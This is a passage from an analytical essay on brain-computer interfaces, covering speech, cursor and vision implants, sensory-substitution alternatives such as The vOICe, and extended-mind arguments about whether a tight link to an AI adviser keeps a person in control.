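The falling error rates matter more than the changes in speed. If errors were independent, the probability of getting every word in a ten-word sentence right would be (1 − *e*)¹⁰, where *e* is the word error rate. That probability is about 6% when a quarter of the words are wrong, 55% at Neuralink's error rate and 90% when one word in a hundred is wrong.

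Neuralink's result is very good for a first week. It is almost as fast as the 2023 record and has far fewer errors, but it is hard to compare with Harrell's results. The Chinese commentary *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) points out that 75 could be a peak or an average, and that the researchers may have set the test sentences in advance.

An implant's accuracy can differ greatly between tests and everyday use. Harrell used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences. He rated 53.3% of them as completely correct and 26.1% as mostly correct, corrected another 12.9% and rejected the rest. Fatigue and his habit of running several sentences together lowered accuracy. The longest error-free passage had 215 words.

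Because the language model always produces English words, its mistakes can look like something a person might say. Harrell rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct. A listener could not tell which part was wrong, so Harrell has to check the text himself.

His records suggest that a faster decoder would have shortened only a small part of the time the system was running. He produced 1.96 million words, which take about 580 hours at 56 words per minute, or about 15% of that time. The rest included controlling the computer and periods when he was not using the system.

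Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink's goal for speech is 140 words per minute. This speed would greatly help someone who cannot speak, but it is slower than clear narration.

### Cursors and typing

Implants that move a cursor have come closer to matching able-bodied users. Noland Arbaugh took 133 days to reach 9.51 bits per second, according to ElonX, while a later Neuralink participant, Nick, passed 10 within his first week. Tesla North reports that able-bodied people using a mouse score 8 to 10 on the same kind of test, so the best implant users are now about as fast.

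People can also type by trying to move their fingers as if on a keyboard. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong. Participants calibrated the system by attempting as few as 30 sentences. Neuralink's users have reached 40 words per minute with a similar method, according to Tesla North.

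Even for someone with paralysis, a simpler device can be faster than an implant. Card and colleagues had Harrell select squares on a screen with his implant and with an eye tracker. With small squares, the implant was much faster, at 2.90 bits per second against 0.80 for the eye tracker. With large squares, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.59 against 1.67. Harrell usually selects the speech program's large buttons with his eyes and keeps the neural cursor for his own computer, where the targets are smaller.

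### A sheep at 200 bits per second

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports the highest published rate, more than 200 bits per second through the company's Connexus implant, and describes this as over 20 times faster than Neuralink's initial results. Researchers played sequences of tones to sheep, recorded from their auditory cortex and had a computer work out which tones had been playing, so the rate doesn't measure how fast a subject can express anything.

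The score measures how much information per second the computer's answers give about the tones, so it depends on how many different tones the researchers play and how quickly they play them. The sheep do not choose the tones or need to pay attention to them. Their ears and auditory cortex relay the signal from a loudspeaker to a computer. Neuralink's cursor score, by contrast, includes the time a person needs to see a target, steer toward it and select it.

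The company also made a demonstration in which the sheep appear to transmit text. The researchers assigned a sequence of five tones to each character, played the sequences, and converted the decoded tones back into text at the pace of a skilled reader. They could have used fewer tones per character, but longer sequences reduced errors. If a skilled reader reads 238 words per minute, the English text carried about 20 bits per second, far less than the headline figure.

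This is a useful test of hardware because it shows that the device can still collect detailed signals after ten months in the sheep. It also measures delay, which a score in words per minute can leave out. The implant reached 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and more than 100 with a delay of 11 milliseconds. In the company's video-game demonstration, a delay of half a second made the game unplayable.

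Paradromics says its device beat the rate of transcribed speech, which it puts at about 40 bits per second, and that this gives it high confidence in a communication device for people. The result makes it less likely that the hardware will be the limit. But recording 200 bits per second of information about tones does not mean a user can come up with things to say at that rate.

The company has since begun testing the implant in people. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used it to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren by phone. Her first freely chosen sentence was "Okay, I have a lot to say", and the decoder got every word right. These results are much better evidence of communication than the sheep experiment, but a few successful sentences do not show how fast the implant conveys information.

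### What healthy people already have

People who can use their hands and voice have several fast ways to give information to an AI without surgery. One of the newest is a wristband that reads the electrical signals of muscles. Kaifosh, Reardon and colleagues at Meta described it in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (2025). The wearer makes small hand gestures or writes with the fingers as if holding a pen, and software recognises the movements.

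Test users of the wristband wrote 20.9 words per minute and made 0.88 recognised gestures per second. The researchers trained the software on data from thousands of people, so it worked for new users without individual training. Adapting it to a particular person improved handwriting recognition by 16%. The wristband is slower than a keyboard, but its wearer can answer an AI agent without taking out a phone.

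| Method | User | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Head-controlled mouse | Harrell | 6 |
| Handwriting with the muscle-signal wristband | Test users | 21 |
| Implant, attempted finger movements | Brown's fastest participant | 22 |
| Speech implant at home | Harrell | 56 |
| Speech implant, first week | Neuralink's participant | 75 |
| Keyboard | Fast typist | 120 |
| Voice | Clear narration | 160 |

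Harrell communicated about nine times faster with the speech implant than with his head-controlled mouse. A healthy speaker using the best speech implant in the table would communicate less than half as fast as they could by talking. Many people type more slowly than 75 words per minute, so an implant might be faster than typing for them, but they could also dictate.

These figures may underestimate how fast a healthy person could communicate with an implant, because ALS affects how fast people can attempt to speak. No study has measured a healthy person's speed with one. But even a perfect decoder of attempted speech would receive words only as fast as its user attempted them, and a healthy person can already speak that fast aloud. The implant could let them communicate silently, which would help in a meeting or on a train.

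The wristband shows why implants have little room to improve on hand movements either. In someone with intact nerves, a command from the motor cortex reaches the muscles within a few hundredths of a second, and a device on the skin can detect it there. An implant could receive the command slightly earlier and might distinguish finer movements, but the person would still have to decide on each one.

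The risk of surgery is also harder to justify for a healthy person. Harrell was losing his ability to communicate with almost everyone, and he explains that ALS gave him "a different calculation of risk". After two years of successful use, he writes that he can do everything a normal computer user does, "just slower". The gain for people with paralysis is large and well documented, but a healthy person would have to accept surgery for a speed advantage that no implant has yet shown.

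### Thoughts that are slow to put into words

Supporters of implants can reply that speed shouldn't be measured in words. An architect may picture a room in a moment but need several minutes to describe it. Someone reading an AI's plan may sense that it is wrong before they can explain why. If electrodes could capture the image or the judgement directly, the user might save much more time than by dictating faster.

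The best remaining argument for output implants in healthy people is that brain activity may reveal more than people say. None of the results for speech or cursors rule this out, and there is some evidence for it. Paradromics found distinct patterns of activity for attempted speech and for imagined speech, in which people say words in their heads without trying to talk. Jiang expects better recordings to reveal movements being prepared, shifts of attention, emotions and the brain's response to errors.

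A mental image may contain less detail than it seems to. An architect who pictures a room may not have decided how many windows it has. If an AI turns recorded brain activity into a detailed drawing, it has to choose the number of windows, and the architect still has to decide whether that number is right.

Healthy people can also point, sketch or choose between examples to express what they cannot easily describe. Suppose an AI shows the architect eight drawings, the architect picks the closest, and the AI produces eight variations on it. Each choice conveys up to 3 bits, so ten rounds can distinguish about a billion possibilities. An implant would have to do better than this, and no experiment has compared the two.

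### When a decoded thought becomes a statement

Jiang raises a more basic difficulty. Brain activity can be readable without being something the person wants to say. A word may become active as one of several candidates. A person may prepare a movement and then cancel it, or feel a preference that they would not endorse in public. A speech decoder has to separate words the user means to say from words they are reading, imagining or holding back. Jiang argues that a decoded state becomes the user's own expression only once the user recognises, selects and authorises it.

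People do not normally approve each sentence before they speak, because they already do much of the selecting when they choose what to say aloud. Attempted speech is similar, because Harrell has to make a deliberate effort to produce each word. Separate approval becomes more necessary as a decoder moves from deliberate attempts to thoughts that the user has not yet decided to express.

Harrell still checks his sentences because the decoder makes mistakes. He rates each one by looking at a button or using the cursor. The researchers keep training the decoder on the sentences he confirms as correct, which are the computer's only record of what he meant in everyday conversation.

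More electrodes would not remove the time a user spends checking decoded sentences. Harrell's sentences average 10.7 words, which take about 11.5 seconds to attempt at 56 words per minute. If a future implant could decode such a sentence instantly, the user would still need 2.7 seconds to read it at 238 words per minute, and another 0.5 to 1 second to approve it by looking at a button. A user who checked every sentence could therefore approve about 175 to 200 words per minute, only slightly more than the 160 words per minute of clear narration.

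This estimate assumes that the user checks each sentence by reading it in full. A person could skip the check for casual remarks, or recognise a familiar phrase at a glance. Images might also be quicker to check, because people can often see at once whether a picture resembles what they had in mind. An implant that could decode mental images accurately might save a lot of time even if the user had to approve every picture.

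### Where prediction could save time

Jiang accepts that prediction can speed up communication by reducing the selections a user has to make. Typing leaves considerable room for this, because picking one of 26 letters takes up to 4.7 bits of pointing, while a letter of English conveys only about one bit. With perfect prediction, someone who controls a cursor at 10 bits per second could write 10 letters per second, or 120 words per minute. Real systems are much slower because they guess wrong and users need time to read the suggestions.

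An AI agent that has detailed information about its owner can draft a whole reply, which the owner can approve with a single tap. This would help implant users a great deal, but most of the benefit comes from the language model, so it is equally available to someone using a mouse.

Electrodes could add evidence about what the user is about to do. A computer might highlight a button as soon as the brain begins to prepare a movement toward it, then wait for the click. It might also pause an agent when the user's brain responds as if to an error, before the user has found the words to object. A false alarm would waste a few seconds. Treating brief interest as approval would do much more harm if the agent were about to make an irreversible payment.

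## Whether implants put information in better than a trained sense does

According to AI Shift News, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said in October 2026 that sending information into the brain is a bigger problem than reading it out. Vision for blind people is the best test of whether implants are the right way to send it, because engineers have tried to deliver camera images both through electrodes in the cortex and through the ears.

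### From an electric current to a spot of light

To produce a phosphene, engineers first have to choose which neurons to stimulate. The primary visual cortex (V1) contains a map of the visual field, so stimulating a patch of V1 produces a phosphene at the point that patch normally handles. *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* describes early experiments in which phosphenes appeared as soon as the current started and disappeared as soon as it stopped.

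The current also has to stay near its target. An electrode on the surface of the brain needs milliamperes, which activate several millimetres of cortex and produce a large phosphene. An electrode that penetrates the cortex needs about a hundredth as much and activates neurons within a few hundred micrometres, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shape perception via a high-channel-count neuroprosthesis in monkey visual cortex*.

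Even in that small volume, some neurons normally respond to vertical edges and others to horizontal ones, and some respond when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. The current makes many of them fire together, which a natural scene would rarely do.

Engineers also have to limit the electric charge in each pulse, which is the current multiplied by its duration. In one of Chen's monkeys, the median current needed for a visible phosphene was 23 microamperes. Each half of a pulse lasted 170 microseconds, so it delivered

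23 µA × 170 µs ≈ 3.9 nanocoulombs.

The second half of each pulse reverses the current to remove the charge, because leftover charge can corrode the electrode and harm the tissue. Nobody knows how much stimulation a person's visual cortex can tolerate through thousands of electrodes every day for years.

Each electrode needs a different current, and reporting on hundreds of them one at a time would tire a blind user. Chen and colleagues found that activity in V4, a later visual area, predicted the current needed in V1 almost perfectly, so a future implant might calibrate itself while its user does something else.

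### Why phosphenes do not add up to a picture

Yoshor (2020), in *Abstracts from the Fourth Bioelectronic Medicine Summit*, describes the difficulty of combining phosphenes like pixels on a screen, and recommends tracing a shape across the cortex by stimulating electrodes in sequence. People could recognise simple forms traced this way, but not when the same electrodes drew the whole form at once.

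The number of electrodes was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain this difference. *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* reproduced the difference using a computer model that predicts what a patient will see. The model leaves out electrical interference between electrodes, so its results suggest that the main problem lies in perception. People see separate spots and fail to group them into one object.

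Some obstacles to a clear picture are engineering problems. Better materials could make electrodes last longer, and new surgical methods could reach the large part of the visual cortex that lies inside folds. Others would remain even with perfect electrodes, because nobody knows the full pattern of activity that makes a person see, for example, a smooth grey wall. Current spread involves both kinds of problem, since finer electrodes would let engineers activate particular neurons, but they would then need to know which ones to activate.

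### Monkeys that recognised letters

Chen and colleagues had more success drawing whole shapes at once. They implanted 1,024 electrodes in each of two sighted monkeys, 896 in V1 and the rest in V4. Before the operation, the monkeys learned to identify 16 letters on a screen, including letters made of a few dots, by looking toward a target.

In the main test, 8, 10 or 15 electrodes produced the shape of one of two letters, such as T or L, for a sixth of a second, and the monkeys had to identify the letter. They also judged whether two phosphenes lay side by side or one above the other, and which way a sequence of three phosphenes moved. Guessing would give 50% correct answers in every task.

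| Task | Monkey L, electrodes | Monkey L, screen | Monkey A, electrodes | Monkey A, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of two dots | 70% | 83% | 64% | 79% |
| Direction of motion | 76% | 74% | 69% | 89% |
| One of two letters | 81% | 88% | 71% | 93% |

The monkeys did better than chance within the first few trials, even though the researchers used new sets of electrodes. When the electrodes drew patterns that did not form letters, the monkeys still did no better than chance after 100 trials. This shows they were using what they already knew about letters, so it is a good example of matched encoding. Dadarlat's monkeys needed tens of thousands of trials to learn an arbitrary code.

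The electrodes still conveyed very little information. If both letters are equally likely and the monkey confuses them equally often in each direction, a choice with accuracy *p* conveys

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

An accuracy of 81% conveys 0.3 bits per letter, and 71% conveys 0.13. Choosing among more letters could convey more, but the monkeys never had to choose from all 16 when letters were presented through the electrodes. The team cites simulations suggesting that a few hundred electrodes could be enough to recognise letters, while fluent reading may require thousands.

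### A blind volunteer with 96 electrodes

Fernández and colleagues reported the closest human equivalent in 2021, in a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. According to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*, 88 of the implant's 96 electrodes produced phosphenes, and electrodes only 0.4 mm apart could produce separate ones. She located objects with 100% accuracy in one test. Surgeons removed the implant after six months, as planned, without complications.

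Reading was much harder. *Clinical Progress and Optimization of Information Processing in Artificial Visual Prostheses* reports that she recognised only five of the 26 letters (I, L, C, V and O). Her phosphenes covered less than 4 degrees of the visual field, or about 5 cm at arm's length.

A much older implant did better at letters with only six electrodes. *Playing the electric light orchestra* reports that the implant's phosphenes stood for the six dots of a braille cell, and that the letters could be read with 73 to 85% accuracy. Six dots, each on or off, give 2⁶ = 64 patterns, more than enough for the alphabet. The tests are not directly comparable, but for short messages a simple code with a few distinct spots may work better than drawing letters.

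Speed is another problem. A patient who received an implant from Giles Brindley, a pioneer of these devices, read at most 8.5 characters per minute in a test. That is 1.7 words per minute, or about 0.14 bits per second at one bit per character. Sighted adults read non-fiction about 140 times as fast.

Other cortical implants provide similarly crude vision. Blind users of Orion, which has 60 electrodes, could locate fist-sized targets and detect a moving bar, according to *Advances in neuroprostheses*. Laws reports that the Illinois Institute of Technology's implant does not replace a cane or guide dog, and that its users cannot recognise loved ones' faces.

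### Electrodes that stop working

In *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) followed the same two monkeys for over three years, with discouraging results. In one monkey, 98% of the electrodes tested early on produced phosphenes, compared with 24% of those tested 20 months later. In the other, the share fell from 93% to 5% in about three months. The team did not test exactly the same electrodes each time, but that seems unlikely to explain such large drops.

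The implants also damaged the monkeys' natural sight. Two to three years after surgery, the monkeys detected small spots of light about 90 to 93% of the time in most of the area tested, but only about 65% of the time in the part of the visual field that corresponded to the implant. New tissue had grown around the electrodes and pushed the cortex down by as much as 5 mm.

This may exaggerate the danger of other designs. The surgeons packed 16 rigid arrays close together and glued them in place, and similar arrays have lasted more than 1,500 days in the movement and touch areas of the human brain. Neuralink's threads are thinner and more flexible. Stimulation may even have benefits. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes an improvement in visual function after stimulation of the human visual cortex. But a vision implant for people has to last for decades, and no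 design has yet done so.

### Touch through the cortex

Touch is a more encouraging case. Jiang cites a 2021 experiment by Flesher and colleagues, in which a paralysed man controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. When sensors in the robot's hand touched something, other electrodes stimulated his somatosensory cortex, and he felt the contact in his own hand. The median time he needed to grasp and move an object fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds.

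Valle and colleagues showed in 2025 that stimulating several electrodes together can make people feel an edge on the skin, and that stimulating them in sequence can produce a feeling of movement. These sensations provide more detail than a single point of contact, but far less than a hand normally provides.

Producing a sense of touch by stimulating the cortex helps because a few simple, well-timed signals let the user know when the robot has made contact. The user already knows what touch feels like and can correct the movement immediately. A paralysed person may have no working nerves between hand and brain, but a healthy person operating a robot could get the same cue from a vibrating glove.

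### Blindsight in December 2026

Musk said in the autumn of 2026 that Neuralink's vision implant was "ready from an engineering standpoint" and needed only regulatory approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*. Radar Digital reports that the company had still released no results from people by 3 December, and IBTimes UK's *'Superhuman Capabilities'* (2026) calls the device's safety and effectiveness unproven.

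The public evidence from animals is thin too. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that a monkey had looked toward the intended phosphene at least two-thirds of the time. This suggests the monkey saw something in roughly the right place, but not that it saw a picture. In September 2026, a story spread about a blind cat that had received the implant, but AI Shift News traced it to fake news sites.

Musk has said that the first images will be crude, "like Atari graphics", but he expects later versions to surpass natural sight and to show infrared, ultraviolet and radar (MobiHealthNews' *Elon Musk’s Neuralink device Blindsight gets FDA breakthrough device designation*). A sighted person can already view an infrared camera's images on a screen.

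### How The vOICe turns a picture into sound

The vOICe is a program that turns camera images into sound. Its inventor, Peter Meijer, argues in The vOICe's *Think different* that the program is a better choice for blind people than Blindsight or other implants in the visual cortex.

The program scans each image from left to right in one second. Height becomes pitch and brightness becomes loudness, so a bright diagonal line that climbs to the right makes a rising tone. In simplified form, the sound at time *t* is

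*s*(*t*) = Σ *b*(*x*, *y*) sin(2π*f*(*y*)*t*),

where *b* is the brightness of each point in the column *x* that the scan has reached, and *f*(*y*) is the pitch for height *y*. The sum covers all the points in that column. By default an image has 176 columns and 64 rows, so each column lasts less than six thousandths of a second.

A beginner can easily hear that a line is rising. Recognising a doorway in a full image is much harder, because the user has to separate many overlapping tones and remember the start of the sweep while listening to the end. Meijer admits that the program sounds like an annoying cacophony at first.

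### Checking Meijer's comparison

Meijer's case starts with resolution. The default image has 11,264 points, but Meijer estimates the effective resolution at between 30 × 30 and 60 × 60. That is still far more than the 60 electrodes in Orion or the 96 in Fernández's implant. Independent evidence supports part of this. Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi reported in 2012 that some people blind from birth, after tens of hours of training, scored better than 20/400, a common threshold for blindness. However, the participants identified simple test shapes, which is easier than interpreting a busy street. Meijer is more optimistic, estimating that 20/160 to 20/240 is achievable.

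The estimates of Blindsight's resolution are weaker still. They come partly from the chatbots Grok and ChatGPT, and nobody has measured its resolution in a person.

Meijer also suggests that Chen's monkeys may have memorised what each pattern stood for instead of seeing a letter. The control experiment makes this unlikely, because the monkeys could not learn new patterns quickly. But they might have relied on a single feature that distinguished the two letters, such as a phosphene near the top right. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the monkeys perceived simple shapes than that they could read.

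Meijer is somewhat too pessimistic about the field of view. The white paper puts earlier implants at 1 to 2 degrees, but the electrodes in Chen's monkeys reached up to 9 degrees from the centre of gaze in one animal and 5 in the other. Meijer is still right that users would have a narrow view, because the electrodes covered only part of one quadrant.

The argument about seizures is harder to check. Showing a textured or shaded surface would require many electrodes to be active at once, and 10,000 electrodes at 10 to 20 microamperes each would add up to 100 to 200 milliamperes. Meijer concludes that implants can safely show only a few lines and edges. William Dobelle's early implants led to seizures, infections and system failures, according to *Advances in implantable bionic devices for blindness*, but their electrodes sat on the surface of the brain, where much more current is needed. Chen's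 team never stimulated more than 15 electrodes at once to draw a letter. The danger is plausible, but nobody has established how much stimulation would cause a seizure.

Meijer's argument is stronger for people born blind. Musk has promised that Blindsight will work for people who have never seen, but adults whose visual cortex never learned to process sight may not see phosphenes at all. Rush University Medical Center's *A phase 1 clinical trial to determine the feasibility* requires participants in the Illinois trial to have had normal or near-normal vision for at least their first ten years. This requirement shows what the researchers expect, but it does not prove that an implant would fail in people born blind. The vOICe avoids the problem because its users need to have learned to hear, not to see.

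The closest thing to a direct comparison was a 2018 contest in Russia, in which a blind user of The vOICe beat two people with Argus II implants. Those implants were in the retina, not the brain, and three contestants are too few to show which approach works better. Wide availability is a poor measure of success. Meijer counts over 500,000 Android installations but only "many thousands" of devices in active use, which suggests that most people who try the program do not keep using it.

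### PRIMA and the surviving retina

The strongest recent result for artificial sight came from PRIMA, an eye implant for people with geographic atrophy. This advanced form of age-related macular degeneration destroys the light-detecting cells at the centre of the retina. A surgeon places a chip 2 mm across, with 378 light-sensitive pixels, beneath the damaged area. Glasses with a camera project the scene onto the chip in near-infrared light, and each pixel converts that light into a small current. Surviving cells in the retina process the signal and send it along the optic nerve.

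The PRIMA trial, published in 2025, enrolled 38 people. Researchers tested 32 of them after a year, and 26 had a meaningful improvement in reading an eye chart. The average gain was about 25 letters, or five lines. Most participants reported using the device at home to read letters, numbers or words. Part of the gain came from the camera's zoom, and the trial had no separate control group. Nineteen people had serious side effects, most of which cleared up within two months.

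An earlier retinal chip showed the advantage of working with the eye's own circuits. *Subretinal electronic chips allow blind patients to read letters* describes a 1,500-pixel chip tested in three blind people. One could read large letters as complete words without training.

PRIMA has far fewer pixels than Chen's monkeys had electrodes, yet its users can read. It replaces only the first step of seeing and relies on the retina and brain for the rest, much as a cochlear implant relies on the auditory nerve. This works only when enough of the retina survives. Science Corporation, which owns PRIMA, says nearly 5 million people worldwide have the end-stage disease. The company won clearance to sell the device in Europe in 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*).

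| | The vOICe | Implants in the visual cortex | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resolution** | 176 × 64 points; perhaps 30 × 30 to 60 × 60 in effect | 60 electrodes in Orion, 96 in Fernández's volunteer | 378 pixels |
| **Refresh rate** | One image per second; faster settings lose detail | Not established for everyday use | About 30 per second |
| **Training** | Tens of hours for simple shapes; extensive for daily life | Phosphenes at once; some letters after training | Months of rehabilitation |
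| **Immediate experience of light** | No; some long-term users report it | Yes, in people who used to see | Yes |
| **Main risks** | Masks some natural sounds | Brain surgery, infection, seizures, tissue damage | Eye surgery and damage to the retina |
| **Cost** | Little for someone with a smartphone | Neuralink's plans assume at least $50,000 per operation | An implant, special glasses and eye surgery |
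| **People born blind** | Can learn to use it | No evidence that they would see | Not suitable |

For someone who has lost their sight to geographic atrophy, PRIMA has the best evidence. For someone with no usable retina, The vOICe conveys more detail than the cortical implants tested so far, at much lower risk. However, it takes a lot of practice and does not reliably restore the experience of light, which some people may reasonably value more than the extra detail.

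### What would carry over to a healthy person

Someone with working eyes has much less to gain from a cortical implant than a blind volunteer does, and more to lose. Phosphenes would appear on top of the natural scene, and if the implant damaged the cortex, as it did in Chen's monkeys, the user would see less of the real world.

The comparison with The vOICe also depends on what the user wants to receive. A blind person may want the raw image to explore for themselves. But an AI's message starts as words, and turning these into phosphenes or sweeps of sound would make them harder to understand. Blind users of The vOICe can also have an AI model describe the scene aloud while they listen to the image.

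PRIMA's success does not help the case for merging people with AI either. It shows that implants work best when they send signals in at an early stage of sensory processing and leave most of the work to natural circuits. In a healthy person, an ordinary screen sends its signal in one stage earlier, as light, and uses the whole eye.

A cortical implant might be useful for a signal that must arrive while the eyes, ears and skin are all busy, or for one that feels like part of the body. The robotic arm experiment makes the second use plausible. To justify surgery in a healthy person, though, researchers would have to show that cortical touch works better than vibration on the skin for the same task.

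### Whether knowledge or skills could be written in

Some supporters of merging hope to go beyond messages and load a skill or a body of knowledge into the brain like a file. Jiang uses the term "input myth" for the idea that more stimulation capacity would lead to instant abilities.

The objection to copying a pianist's brain activity also applies to riding a bicycle. Learners make errors, feel them and correct them, which gradually adjusts their sight, balance and movement to how the bicycle responds.

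Facts do not depend on muscles in this way, so the argument about skills does not rule out writing them into the brain. But electrodes produce brief activity, whereas remembering a fact requires lasting changes in the connections between neurons. Those connections differ from person to person. To write in "the agent has booked the hotel", engineers would have to work out how the particular person's brain represents the agent and the hotel, link the two in the right way, and avoid disturbing other memories that use the same neurons.

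Experiments on mice show that researchers can create a very simple memory artificially. In 2019, Vetere and colleagues stimulated neurons that normally respond to a particular smell together with pathways involved in reward or aversion. The mice later sought out or avoided the real smell, although they had never encountered it. The researchers could do this because they already knew which neurons responded to the smell and could activate them with optogenetics, but no comparable map exists for the meaning of a sentence.

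Writing a single fact into the brain would also save very little time, since a person can read a short sentence in a second or two. Writing in a whole subject, such as medicine or law, would save an enormous amount of time, but engineers would have to understand far more of the neural code, because a subject consists of many facts that depend on each other and on what the learner already knows.

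## Whether a tight coupling gives the person control of the AI

People who want to merge with AI hope that a close link will keep them in charge. A link can be close because it carries a lot of data, because it is always available, or because the person relies on it without checking. Philosophers have long argued about what makes a device part of someone's mind, and in the best-known answer, the amount of data the link carries matters little.

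### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he keeps what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They count the notebook as part of his mind because it does the same job for him as memory does for her.

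They list four features that make the case convincing:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he reads there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three crucial but are less sure about the fourth.

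None of these features requires surgery or a fast connection. Clark and Chalmers write that when it comes to belief, "there is nothing sacred about skull and skin". They also consider the objection that Inga's link to her memory is much faster than Otto's link to his notebook. They reply by imagining Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. Lucy may think less efficiently, but she still believes what she remembers.

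Their other example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Mentally turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Clark and Chalmers imagine a future player with an implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They see no good reason to count turning a shape with the implant as thinking but not turning it with the button. Clark has kept to this view. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* quotes his later claim that the physical machinery of thought can "be spread across the biological organism and the world".

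Clark and Chalmers's argument supports Musk's idea that people with phones are already part machine, but it weakens his reason for wanting electrodes. If the argument is right, a phone that someone always carries and trusts could be as much a part of them as an implant.

### Being connected to a mind and being part of one

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of assuming that anything closely connected to a thinker takes part in the thinking. They point out that nerve cells connect to the muscles they control but are not part of those muscles. They add that a rock would not become part of someone's memory just because that person always carried it and trusted it.

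Adams and Aizawa think the kind of process involved is what matters. Unlike the word "dog", a thought about a dog does not depend on people's agreement for its meaning. They propose that a process is cognitive only if it has meaning that does not depend on such agreement, which would rule out the ink in Otto's notebook. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive. A defender of Clark can reply that a part of a thinking system need not think by itself, since no single neuron knows arithmetic.

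Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) consider a similar question about generative AI in *ChatGPT, extended*. They built Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. Before it answers, software searches a database of 58 of Clark's publications and adds the most relevant passages to the question. *ChatGPT, extended* concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended AI system, even though the database seems to do for the model what the notebook does for Otto. Clark evidently does not think that every outside store a system relies on becomes part of it.

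Settling this dispute would not settle who is in control, because people do not control everything that is part of them, such as a cramping leg. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) draws a more useful distinction between a person extended by a tool, written A[E], and a group of two agents, written A + E. A taxi driver who relies on a navigation app is A[E], because the app has no destination of its own. An AI that forms plans and carries them out looks more like a second agent, however closely someone is connected to it.

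The person could even become an extension of the AI. According to *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark thinks that the biological organism remains the core of extended thinking and is "currently the most active element". The article argues that the internet also allows people to extend a machine's thinking. If an AI does most of the planning and occasionally asks a person for a judgement, it may be more accurate to call the person part of the AI's system than to call the AI part of the person's.

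### The same advice by ear, skin and cortex

Suppose a woman has an AI adviser that examines every payment her other agents want to make and recommends that she approve or refuse it. The adviser could recommend refusal through a voice in an earpiece that says "refuse", a wristband that buzzes on the inside of her wrist, or an electrode in her visual cortex that produces a flash on the left. After a year of practice, she responds equally fast to all three and nearly always does what the adviser recommends.

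All three versions satisfy Clark and Chalmers' first three conditions equally well, but none satisfies the fourth, which requires that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past. Otto chose what to write in his notebook, whereas the woman has never considered this payment before, and the advice she receives comes from somebody else.

The three versions might differ in whether the advice feels like her own. Spoken advice will probably keep sounding like someone else's opinion, but she may stop noticing a vibration. *The reappearing tool* (Wheeler, 2018) discusses North Sense, a small device attached to the chest with piercings that vibrates when the wearer faces north. Liviu Babitz, of the company that makes it, said that after several weeks he sometimes didn't feel the vibrations even though the device was working. He has an interest in saying so, but his report suggests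 that a signal can feel like part of oneself without entering the brain directly. A flash with no visible cause might stay more noticeable than a familiar buzz.

In a fourth, purely speculative version, electrodes make the woman feel reluctant to pay, without any flash or sound. She would probably take this feeling for her own hunch. Urban expects something similar from merging with AI. In a passage quoted in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (niplav, 2021), he writes that when the AI solves a problem, its user will think "Aha! I got it".

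A feeling like that would be much harder to doubt. The woman can ask the voice for its reasons and judge whether they make sense. The buzz and the flash come without reasons, but she knows the adviser sent them, so she can look at her phone for an explanation. If she only feels reluctant, she may not realise there is anything to check.

A person can remove an earpiece or wristband in a moment. An implant could have an off switch, but she would have to trust that the switch worked, and the electrodes would stay in her head. Someone can unplug Harrell's implant, for example, but removing the electrodes would take another operation.

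| How the advice arrives | Whose judgement it seems to be | How she can question it | How she can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice in an earpiece | The adviser's | Ask for reasons | Take the earpiece out |
| Learned vibration | The adviser's at first, perhaps her own later | Look at her phone | Take the wristband off |
| Flash from a cortical electrode | Probably the adviser's | Look at her phone | Use a switch; removal needs surgery |
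| Feeling evoked by electrodes (hypothetical) | Her own | Compare it with an outside record | Use a switch, if she thinks of it |

Even an easy way to switch the device off might not be enough to give the person control. The driver in Telakivi and colleagues' example can find her way around the city with the app but would have hardly any navigation skills without it. They also imagine Reko, a busy father whose AI assistant schedules his days and drafts his messages until he no longer feels in charge of his own decisions. He can stop using it, but he may have lost the habit of choosing for himself. The same could happen to the woman with any of the devices if she stops examining payments herself.

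### Trust and the ability to doubt

The trust that makes Otto's notebook part of his mind is a problem when an AI takes the notebook's place. According to Adams and Aizawa, one of Clark's conditions is that people should not usually examine information from the device critically, "unlike the opinions of other people". But a person supervising an AI has to treat its output as an opinion that could be wrong.

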